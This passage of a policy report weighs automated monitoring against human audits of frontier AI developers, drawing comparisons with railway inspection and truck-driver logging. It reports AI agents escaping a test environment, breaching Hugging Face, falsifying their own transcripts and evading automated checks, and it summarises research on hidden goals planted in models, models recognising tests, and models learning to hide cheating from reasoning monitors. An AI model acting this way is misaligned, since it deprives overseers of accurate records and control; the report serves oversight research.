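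Truck drivers are a closer match because their main complaint is about employers. US rules generally let a long-haul driver drive for 11 hours within a 14-hour working window. Drivers used to record their hours on paper and often falsified the records. Since December 2017, most have had to log their hours with an electronic device connected to the engine.

The sociologist Karen Levy studied drivers as the industry made this change. In *Data Driven* (2022), she argues that drivers broke the hours rules largely because companies paid them by the mile and often paid nothing for waiting at warehouses. Suppose a driver earns 60 cents a mile, drives at 60 miles an hour and waits six hours, unpaid, to unload. He has at most eight driving hours left instead of eleven, so he loses at least $108. He could hide the wait in a paper log. The device makes that much harder, and he still isn't paid for the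 wait.

Levy also found that employers combined the logs with data on location, speed and braking, and could use the combined data to press drivers to keep going when they had legal hours left. Some drivers found ways around the devices, and some roadside officers had trouble reading them. *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) found that drivers broke the hours rules less often after the mandate. But crashes didn't clearly fall, and drivers for small firms committed more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding.

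The drivers' experience supports one of the track unions' arguments, that a device can record one condition accurately without removing the employer's reasons for cutting corners. A geometry car wouldn't have shortened the Joplin inspector's 16-hour day. The comparison is limited, though, because drivers can respond to the log by speeding, whereas measuring a rail doesn't affect its condition.

### What has changed minds

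No study seems to have compared track inspectors' views before and after a waiver. The evidence on what earns workers' trust is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from other industries.

The Federal Railroad Administration has sometimes made a test committee, which can include union members, a condition of a waiver. It described experience with waivers that involved this much consultation as "generally positive", but there were only about eight such requests from 2019 to 2022, and the agency cited no survey of the workers.

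The FRA's advisory working group on track inspection, which included unions, had less success. After five years, it agreed that the machines improve safety, which the unions already accepted, but it did not agree on how to use them in the inspection rules. Including unions in such a group can help the parties agree on evidence, but it doesn't settle who benefits from the hours saved.

**Access to data.** The evidence that withholding data causes distrust is stronger than the evidence that sharing it builds trust. BMWED says that when BNSF began cutting visits, a technical problem had kept the railway's track charts and timetables out of the public docket, and that other parts of the filing remained redacted. The union argued that nobody could check whether the railway had met the conditions. Publishing the charts would have removed one of its complaints, though it would probably still have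 opposed the cuts.

Truck drivers won limits on how employers use monitoring data by going to court. In 2011 a federal appeals court threw out an earlier electronic-log rule because the government had not dealt with the risk that employers would use the devices to harass drivers. The later rule prohibits such harassment and gives drivers copies of their records and a say over edits. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which had brought the case, sued over the new rule too and lost in 2016. The protections didn't win over the association, but many of its members work for themselves and had little to gain from limits on employers.

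**Authority to stop work.** The 2024 proposal would have kept visual inspectors' power to act at once on what they found, and the Titus amendment would strengthen their control over repairs. Neither has taken effect, so there are no results to compare. The FRA's expectation that inspectors will act before a condition reaches the limit gives them some support, but it doesn't cover cases where a manager disagrees.

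The best example of a job guarantee winning workers' cooperation comes from the US West Coast docks. In 1960 the dockworkers' union agreed to let employers bring in machinery and drop old work rules. In return, employers guaranteed registered dockworkers against layoffs and paid for benefits such as early retirement. Members voted for the deal, so many evidently accepted machines on those terms. The guarantee secured their cooperation for about a decade. But by 1971 containers were moving work away from the docks, the guarantee no longer matched the threat to their jobs, and the dockworkers began a strike that lasted 134 days in all.

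### What miners can do that track workers can't

Miners have a formal role that track workers lack. When a mine operator petitions to change a standard, the miners' representative is a party to the case, and an appeal normally keeps the old standard in force. The representative can also file its own petition.

Track workers got a comment period and a promise of training. Their union, BMWED, asked BNSF to finish the training before any line switched to fewer inspection visits, but the union had no formal power to delay the change.

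If BMWED had had the same rights as miners, it could have appealed and kept both weekly visits while a judge considered whether the railways had filed enough data. This would have given the union leverage over the employer and a better hearing from the regulator. It is unknown whether this would have earned the inspectors' trust, since no study seems to compare miners' trust in standards changed this way with their trust in other standards. These rights would also have let the union delay a change that made the track safer.

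## Which parts of an audit of an advanced AI developer could be automated?

A track inspector examines rails that stay in one place and mostly shift slowly, whereas an auditor of an advanced AI developer has to examine software that may change from week to week, the hardware that runs it, and the people who decide when to release it. Automated tools can already do part of that work, mainly comparing one record with another. They are much worse at finding faults that nobody has described in advance.

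### What the audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a frontier AI developer as independent verification of the developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, by people with deep access to non-public information. "Frontier" developers are those whose models are no more than a year behind the best. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits, though the paper also proposes strict limits on auditors' financial ties.

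The auditors would cover four kinds of risk: people misusing a model, a model behaving in ways nobody intended, theft of models or data, and wider social harm such as addiction to AI. They would look in three places:

- the models, with the filters, instructions and login systems around them;
- the computing hardware, including how much there is, who can get at it and what the company uses it for;
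- governance, meaning who decides on a release, how staff handle incidents and whether the culture tolerates cutting corners.

An accurate check of one part can still give a wrong picture of the company. Auditors might approve the best-known product while staff use a riskier model internally. The company might loosen a filter the week after the audit, which would change how the model behaves. A thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run it without the safeguards the auditors tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge the company as a whole.

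### Four levels of assurance

Since few audits could go that deep, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much a reader can rely on a finding. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditors get | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Remote access to versions of one system; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
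| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, records of computing use, decision records, interviews | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods nobody has thought of |

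An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-3 auditor might report that the records of computing power rule out any undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 could be achieved immediately. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon.

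Both automated monitoring and human work increase at each level. AAL-3 requires auditors who stay for years and may examine anything. AAL-4 adds several independent teams and rewards for whistleblowers. Unlike the railway waiver, the proposal mostly uses monitoring to supplement people.

### How often to check

Monitoring would still affect how often people inspect, because Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Governance, safety culture and security change slowly, so auditors would review them in depth once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor the things that change fastest, such as how a deployed model responds and how the company has configured it.

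In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) rated audits of AI models high on how quickly their assurance goes out of date, how much they cost and how much they delay releases. They rated audits of the systems around the models medium on all three, and governance audits low. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they imply that automating governance audits would save the least.

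Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart. If that holds for a single company, the results of a three-week audit that starts on release day would be current for about 89 days before the next release, and those of a three-month audit for only about 20. Repeating an AAL-1 audit for every release would cost about $1–2 million a year on the estimates in the table, and wouldn't cover changes between releases.

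### How a finding lapses

As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose findings that expire when their assumptions fail. The auditor writes down the conditions on which a finding rests, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and states what counts as a material change. Software or staff keep a current record of those conditions. When a material change occurs, the finding is flagged or downgraded until somebody reviews it.

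Findings with many conditions would lapse often. Suppose a finding rests on five conditions, and each has an independent 2% chance of failing in any week. The chance that all five still hold after ten weeks is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Someone reading the original report at that point would probably be relying on an outdated finding.

The mechanism resembles the reversion trigger in the railway waiver, except that the trigger returns a railway to its old schedule of inspection visits. When an AI audit finding lapses, nothing replaces it until somebody repeats the review, and the model may stay in use in the meantime.

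Auditors also have to decide which changes matter, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how. If a company changes its settings 50 times a month and every change cancels the audit's finding, each finding lasts less than a day on average. If the company decides which changes are material, it has the same freedom as a railway that chooses how to group its lines. A list of material changes agreed beforehand would be better than either, but nobody yet knows which small changes alter a model's behaviour in dangerous ways.

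An automatic lapse also works only for conditions that somebody wrote down. If an auditor assumes a test environment is sealed without listing that as a condition, no software will cancel the finding when the seal breaks.

### Reading the logs

AI developers can record what their models do. An automated log review scores each record against a list of worrying behaviours and flags any record that scores above a threshold for a person to check. An auditor can then check a random sample of the unflagged records to estimate what the software missed.

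Software's advantage over human readers is that it can read every session. Suppose a company has a million recorded sessions and one in a thousand contains a serious problem. An auditor who reads 300 at random has a 26% chance of seeing at least one problem, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Software that reads all million sessions and recognises only a tenth of the problems would still flag about 100 of them, although false alarms would probably outnumber the real ones.

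Log review is unreliable if a company withholds records or somebody alters them. To deal with withheld records, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw their own samples and to assume the worst where a company refuses access without good reason. A similar assumption applies to American power stations for hours their monitors miss. To guard against alteration, AAL-4 requires logs that show any tampering.

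The software also needs a definition of "worrying". In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that audits should continuously monitor, using statistics, whether a deployed system breaks stated limits. They concede that safety has no agreed specification, and that the correct answers needed to score a system may arrive late or never. Fairness is better defined, but they describe a dispute over it involving COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that it met a different standard of fairness. Both relied on the same data, so more monitoring would not have settled the dispute.

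### Detecting drift in a deployed model

An auditor who has tested one version of a model needs to know whether customers are still using that version. The model's instructions, filters or access to tools may have changed even if the model itself has not, and some requests may go to a different model. Software can compare the current settings with the ones the auditor approved. This check is exact and can be done at low cost, but it depends on the company's own record of its settings.

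The auditor can also test the product from outside. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues suggest building a statistical signature of the approved model. The auditor would send the approved model a fixed set of requests, record the pattern of answers, then send the same requests to the public product at intervals and compare the answers. This would be a back-check, similar to the checks by federal geometry cars.

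The auditor can detect smaller changes if she sends more requests. Suppose the approved version refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests, and a looser filter lowers that to 92%. With 1,000 requests, chance moves the result by about 0.7 percentage points, so the three-point fall stands out clearly. With 100 requests, chance moves it by about 2.2 points, and the auditor could easily dismiss the fall as noise.

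A change that affects only behaviour outside the fixed set of tests will go unnoticed, which is a failure of coverage rather than detection probability. A company that recognised the auditor's requests could also send them to the approved version, much as some American cities had cleaner air on the days when the monitors ran. Brundage and colleagues want tests that imitate ordinary traffic and that the company can't observe. These checks also cover only what outsiders can use, so the auditor needs access inside the company to check models in internal use.

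### Accounting for computing power

Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so records of how a company used its chips can reveal a model it hasn't disclosed. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting. The auditor determines how many chips the company has, calculates the hours available, and subtracts the hours that logs tie to known work.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. In a 30-day month they provide 72 million chip-hours, and the auditor can trace 70 million to known jobs or idle time. A hidden training run that needed 5 million chip-hours could not have happened that month, because only 2 million are unexplained. If the gap were the same for three months, 6 million would be unexplained, enough for that run to be spread across the quarter. The auditor therefore has to add up the gaps across months, and a company has an incentive to keep each month's gap small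 but not zero.

Compute accounting is easier to automate than the other tools because it is mostly subtraction. The difficulty is getting complete and accurate inputs. An auditor who doesn't know about chips the company rents elsewhere will start from an incomplete count and get a falsely reassuring result, and a false log entry can make a hidden run look like routine work. Brundage and colleagues say that compute accounting is technically hard, and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to rely on what the company tells them. AAL-3 calls for cryptographic evidence of where records came from, and AAL-4 adds checks on the chips themselves.

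Unlike the other tools, compute accounting has not been tested in a published trial against a known hidden run, so its detection rate is unknown. It also can't show whether the disclosed models are safe.

### AI agents that probe other models

The hardest part of the audit is discovering how a model behaves in situations nobody has listed. Several groups now give this job to AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes a tool called Petri, in which an auditor model invents scenarios, holds long conversations with the model being tested and simulates the results of that model's actions. A companion tool, Bloom, examines particular kinds of misbehaviour in more depth.

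Researchers test these agents with planted faults, as a railway manager could test inspectors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025 by the company that makes the Claude models, describes three agents:

- An investigator looked for the hidden goal of a model that its makers had trained to conceal it. It succeeded 13% of the time, because it tended to fix on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%.
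- An evaluator built tests for a behaviour that researchers named in advance. In 88% of runs, its tests correctly separated models with the planted behaviour from models without it.
- A third agent held hundreds of conversations in search of anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

The evaluator did best, and it was the only one told what to look for. The investigator's 42% success rate looks low compared with people, since three of four human teams had solved the same puzzle, although four teams are too few for a firm comparison. Pooling the investigator's runs should also have helped more. Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would contain at least one right answer 43% of the time, and Anthropic ran many. The runs probably shared the same mistakes, or the step that combined them often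 missed the right answer. Even these figures may be too high, because Anthropic had developed the investigator on the same puzzle it used for testing.

In a larger test published in February 2026, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's interests, in copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the planted behaviour at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

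| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that has the target write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A second model that supplies many opening words for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| A device that alters the target's internal workings to make it more honest | 22.3% |

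The best tool's 58% success rate overstates how well it works. Half of the models had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it, and such models tend to reproduce those documents when they continue a text. The tool succeeded on about 85% of those models, which implies about 31% on the rest. In the hardest quarter of the models, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

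Two of the tools in the table made the agent perform worse. With Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often as without them, and in half of these runs it used its questions to follow up what Petri had flagged. This looks like the complacency that psychologists observe in people who work with automated aids. The summaries did help with some behaviours, such as undue deference to users, which the agent found in 41 of 64 runs with them and 17 without. But it found the planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's standard scenarios, which cover a fairly narrow range of situations, so scenarios chosen for the target might have worked better.

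Access to the model's internals, which the higher assurance levels require, did not reliably help the agents. On the easiest models, the five tools that read or change internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Agents also failed to use good evidence. In one case a tool pointed to competitive programming problems, which bore directly on the planted fault, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

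Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour leaves clear traces. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might find more faults. All 56 models had a planted fault, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would report a fault in a model that has none.

A third limitation is that test scenarios can be unrealistic. According to *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), auditors that build a scenario from scratch can produce contrived or inconsistent situations and give clues that the exercise is a test. A model that picks up those clues may behave better than it would in real use. Newer methods try to fix this by starting from records of real work and having the tested model continue them.

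Checking a developer's own safety research is no easier. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human and AI auditors both missed most of the flaws planted in research records, and that the best models did about as well as people or better.

On this evidence, a regulator could use such agents to find leads, but a search that finds nothing would not prove that a model is sound, since the agent would have found nothing in about four out of five cases in AuditBench's hardest group.

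### Continuous auditing inside the company

Internal auditors could also run these tools. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers set up an internal audit function, as listed companies and banks already do. It would report to the board instead of to the managers it checks, and it could see sensitive material without that material leaving the company. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance, but internal and outside auditors could work together.

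Gomez and colleagues say internal audits can be yearly, quarterly or twice-yearly, on demand, or continuous. Continuous auditing differs from the company's ordinary monitoring. The security team's software monitors for intruders, whereas a continuous audit would keep checking that the software is running, its logs are complete and somebody answers its alerts. More frequent audits keep the assurance current, but they take time from the safety and development teams that must answer questions, and they require more access to sensitive information, which creates another way for it to leak.

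Auditors can only partly automate the review of decision records. Software can confirm that somebody signed a release checklist before the release and that every exception has an approval. It can't determine whether the signer had read the test results, so the auditor still has to ask. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors at AAL-2 interview staff across several departments to learn how far practice departs from written policy.

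### What the 2026 incidents showed about developers' own monitoring

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that gives the dates when its own monitoring raised an alarm.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What its staff did |
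|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network | Traced it to a test and advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary |
| 5 July | A second alert, after agents had overloaded an internal service | Took the service offline and restricted access; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | No alarm that led to action while agents reached the internet and Hugging Face | Nothing |
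| 19 July | Suspicious internal activity | Linked it to Hugging Face the next day and began containment |

Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but staff let the test continue in June. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the agents' messages in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed the activity.

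An auditor could test this part of a company without advanced tools by having somebody send a harmless imitation of a serious alert and measuring how long it takes to reach a person with the authority to stop the test.

The incident also shows that it matters where the monitoring runs. OpenAI had left out its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It says those safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so an audit of released products would not have covered it.

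OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its tests and, according to its own summary, is putting much more computing power into monitoring its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. OpenAI is also watching more closely which tools agents use, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that this will be enough, because spotting trouble in one record is different from raising a useful alert across millions. The June alert supports his doubt, since people failed to act on it even though it concerned a single episode.

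Independent investigators faced the same problem of scale. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave much of the reading to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". They used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, about the price of a whole AAL-1 audit. That is around $300 a transcript, though some of the credits went on experiments. At that rate, every further 10,000 transcripts would cost about $3 million.

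The investigators took no payment, but they depended on OpenAI in other ways. The company set the dates they could examine, supplied the records and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that the text notes every removal important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their judgements reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. When they pointed out gaps in the records, OpenAI gave them more records and invited them back twice, which an automated feed would not have done.

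Agents had looked for ways to alter the transcripts of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Unlike in Xi'an, where officials interfered with the air that reached the pollution sensors, the system being monitored had changed its own record. An auditor who relies on logs therefore needs a copy that the agents can't reach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents evaded automated checks at both companies and put less effort into avoiding people.

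METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and to need deep access to the company.

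## Could a regulator accept automated monitoring instead of human audits of AI?

The first US law requiring outside audits of advanced AI developers takes effect in 2028, so for now regulators have almost no audit requirements to waive. But lawmakers are still writing the rules and can decide in advance which parts of an audit to leave to software.

### What the law requires

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). California and New York have similar safety laws, but neither requires an independent audit (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

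The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to hire an independent auditor every year if it has annual revenue above $500 million and trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies if that is later. The company must also publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

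The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, which includes following its own framework. A company that follows a weak framework could therefore pass. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the trial there.

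The Act sets who must audit, how often and what the report must contain, but not how the auditor must carry out the inspection. The report has to describe the method and list the people involved, and a lead auditor has to sign it. Within those rules, an auditor could let software do most of the work without asking for permission, provided that this fits "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for AI. Railways needed a waiver to cut inspection visits, whereas an audit firm in Illinois could cut its staff's hours on its own initiative, and outsiders would learn of it only from the report's description of the method.

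The penalties for skipping the audit are also low, at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, while an audit at the second assurance level costs $1 million or more. A company might still prefer to comply, because the state's lawsuit would be public.

The Act contains no waiver clause. It does let a company comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if the state's emergency management agency has designated that standard as substantially equivalent. But the federal standard must require independent third-party audits at least as strict as the state's, so a company can't use this option to replace its auditor with automated monitoring.

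California took a different approach in September 2026 with a law, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), that requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert verifiers of AI safety. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls this a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessments, but the law doesn't require any company to hire a verifier or undergo an audit, so it doesn't prevent a developer from relying on software alone.

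Verifiers applying for the designation must describe the technologies and methods they propose to use, so the agency will have a chance to judge automated methods. But it will approve the verifier as an organisation, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency approves each method of detecting methane.

A companion law will create a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and then ban unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give the client a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. SB 813 defines an AI auditor as a person or an organisation, so a program can't qualify, but a firm that mostly sells monitoring software could.

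European law comes closest to allowing an alternative. The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, but it doesn't require an outside evaluator. Companies may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to use qualified external evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and found nobody qualified.

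The second exception is odd as a safety rule, because it removes the outside check when evaluators are scarce and puts nothing in its place, whereas a waiver would at least require monitoring. A company that doesn't follow the code must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". That wording is broad enough for a company to propose automated monitoring, and the Commission would judge whether it was adequate.

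Everything else is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes the access as employee-like and notes that Anthropic also wants governments to mandate it. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor, but the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". A company could later replace its evaluators with software without breaking the law, though it would be breaking its pledge.

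### Does the railway comparison hold?

Five conditions made it workable to replace some human inspection on the railways with automated monitoring. The table shows how well each one holds for an audit of a whole AI company and for a much smaller job, checking the settings of one model that customers already use.

| Condition | US railways | Audit of a whole AI company | Settings of one deployed model |
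|---|---|---|---|
| A known list of defects | 23 kinds, by the unions' count of the federal rules | No list of faults | Any difference from the approved settings |
| A human baseline | A month of inspection records before each start | None before 2028 | None yet, but auditors could build one in months |
| An instrument the regulator can check | Federal geometry cars measure the same rails | Illinois officials may see only a redacted report | Auditors can plant changes and test the product |
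| A numeric trigger | 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles | No agreed unit to count | One unapproved change |
| A safe state to return to | Two visits a week | No earlier schedule of audits; some harm is permanent | The last approved settings |

Illinois lists ten topics that a framework must cover but doesn't define the "internal controls" that the auditor must assess. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. These incidents are the equivalent of derailments. A monitor needs to detect the conditions that come before them, as track inspectors look for wide gauge or loose bolts, and there is no agreed list of those conditions for AI disasters.

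The baseline will take years to build. If eight companies come under the Illinois Act, three rounds of audits would produce 24 reports. Even if none of them found a serious breach, the true rate of serious breaches that auditors can find could be as high as 12%. The reports also wouldn't show what the auditors missed, because nobody will have audited the same company twice in the same month.

Regulators are less able to check AI monitoring instruments than railway ones. The Illinois Act entitles the state to the auditor's report "with redactions", and only the company has to keep the complete copy. The European Commission can do more because the EU AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model itself, so it could do back-checks if it had the staff.

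A regulator could base a trigger on the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish on how much of their research AI does and how often people step in. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has proposed a threshold at which these figures would limit anything. Choosing one would be hard, because if staff step in half as often as last year, the AI agents may have improved or the staff may have stopped paying attention.

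Whether the last condition can be met depends on what went wrong. A company can restore yesterday's filter in minutes, but it can't recall a stolen copy of the weights. A flaw that gets into a model during training may go unnoticed, and fixing it may require costly retraining. The type of fallback matters too. A railway can return to its old schedule of inspection visits because that schedule was tolerable for decades. AI companies have no such history of human audits, so a regulator that fell back on human audits would be relying on something untried.

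The comparison fails on nearly every row for the whole audit, but it mostly holds for checking a deployed model's settings, because somebody has already decided what the settings should be and the check involves no judgement.

### Speed, scarce auditors and secrets

The best argument for automated monitoring is speed, because audit findings on AI go out of date quickly. Under a yearly audit, a change made on a random day would go unaudited for six months on average, whereas software could catch it within an hour. As with the geometry cars, this is a strong reason to add monitoring, but it doesn't show that the yearly audit can be dropped.

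Embedded evaluators also weaken the argument from speed. An evaluator who works in the building every day can't compare ten thousand settings every hour, but she can find out why a setting changed by asking the next morning.

Auditors are also scarce. Bodkin and colleagues describe the organisations that can do this work as new, relatively small, and dependent on companies letting them in voluntarily. Software would let the same few experts cover more companies, but there are few companies to cover. If ten auditors spent four months a year at each of eight developers, the work would take about 27 full-time people. The hard part is finding 27 people who understand frontier AI and have no ties to the firms that could pay them far more. A regulator that accepts software because experts are scarce also removes a reason to train more of them.

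The third argument is that automated monitoring could better protect company secrets. Any outsider who reads a company's training methods might leak them, while a program could run inside the company and report only whether a condition holds. Brundage and colleagues suggest a version of this, in which AI summarises material too sensitive to share directly. The company would have to be prevented from tampering with the program, because otherwise the report would be no more reliable than the company's own assurances.

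Illinois chose a cruder solution, which lets a company require the auditor to read documents on its premises and ban note-taking and copying. This slows auditors down and makes their conclusions harder to check later, but a person still sees the original material. Software is more attractive when there are too many records for a person to read on site.

### Review without understanding

Bodkin and colleagues make the most direct case against substitution, arguing that approval without understanding is meaningless. By the companies' own figures, AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If AI also reviews that code, a company may have a record of approvals but no employee who knows how the system works. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

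They looked for signs of this in public AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, covering 54,000 to 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. By mid-2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes that showed signs of AI use, and 46% as many on the rest. The results were worst for accounts that submit hundreds of changes a quarter, usually with automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in 2024 and fewer than 30% later.

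Reviewers may be working as hard as ever but have too much to read, so the fall in comments doesn't show that they became careless. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would fall to 35% of its old level, almost exactly what happened to the AI-assisted changes. Each line still gets less attention, which supports the main worry.

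Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand their own work. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to the way a company trains a model, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. For up to ninety minutes, they explain what it does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use software to find and display their work but not to produce answers. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because no one in the industry can.

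A failed audit or a missed audit meeting pauses the release of every system that depends on the audited work. American power stations face a similar rule when their monitors stop working. A department with repeated audit failures would lose its right to release anything.

Random selection keeps the number of meetings down. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, a 99% chance takes 90 audits. Suppose each audit takes two auditors one week. Seventeen audits every three months would keep about three people busy all year at each company, and ninety would need about sixteen. Auditors would then have to choose the riskiest work instead of sampling at random, as the proposal suggests.

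No one has run a comprehension audit, and Bodkin and colleagues call their own grading rules immature. Understanding a system also does not guarantee finding its faults. An expert can explain her own design fluently and still be wrong about whether it works. In the sabotage study described earlier, both human auditors and AI missed most of the planted flaws.

The argument also applies only to work that needs judgement, such as deciding whether a training method is safe. People learn little from comparing two lists of settings, and a program does it better. Bodkin and colleagues let auditors use AI to search and learn. They would accept less human oversight if someone produced a strong safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough). That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the human, as the railway and mine rules do.

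### Models that know they are being tested

Unlike a rail under a track geometry car, an AI model might behave better because it is being inspected. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed.

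A model's ability to recognise tests is a serious objection to automated testing, but it counts against human testing as well. It favours monitoring real use, where there is no test to recognise. It doesn't affect a program that compares files, since that program never queries the model.

### Reasoning that monitors can't read

Monitors of AI agents often read the models' written reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used one model to watch for cheating by another on coding tasks. A monitor that could read the reasoning caught about 95% of the cheating, against about 60% for one that saw only the actions. When they trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it kept cheating and learned to hide its intentions from the monitor.

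A company could do the same damage by accident, for example by rewarding shorter reasoning until people can't follow it. A regulator that had accepted a monitor because of a 95% result would then be relying on one that caught perhaps 60%.

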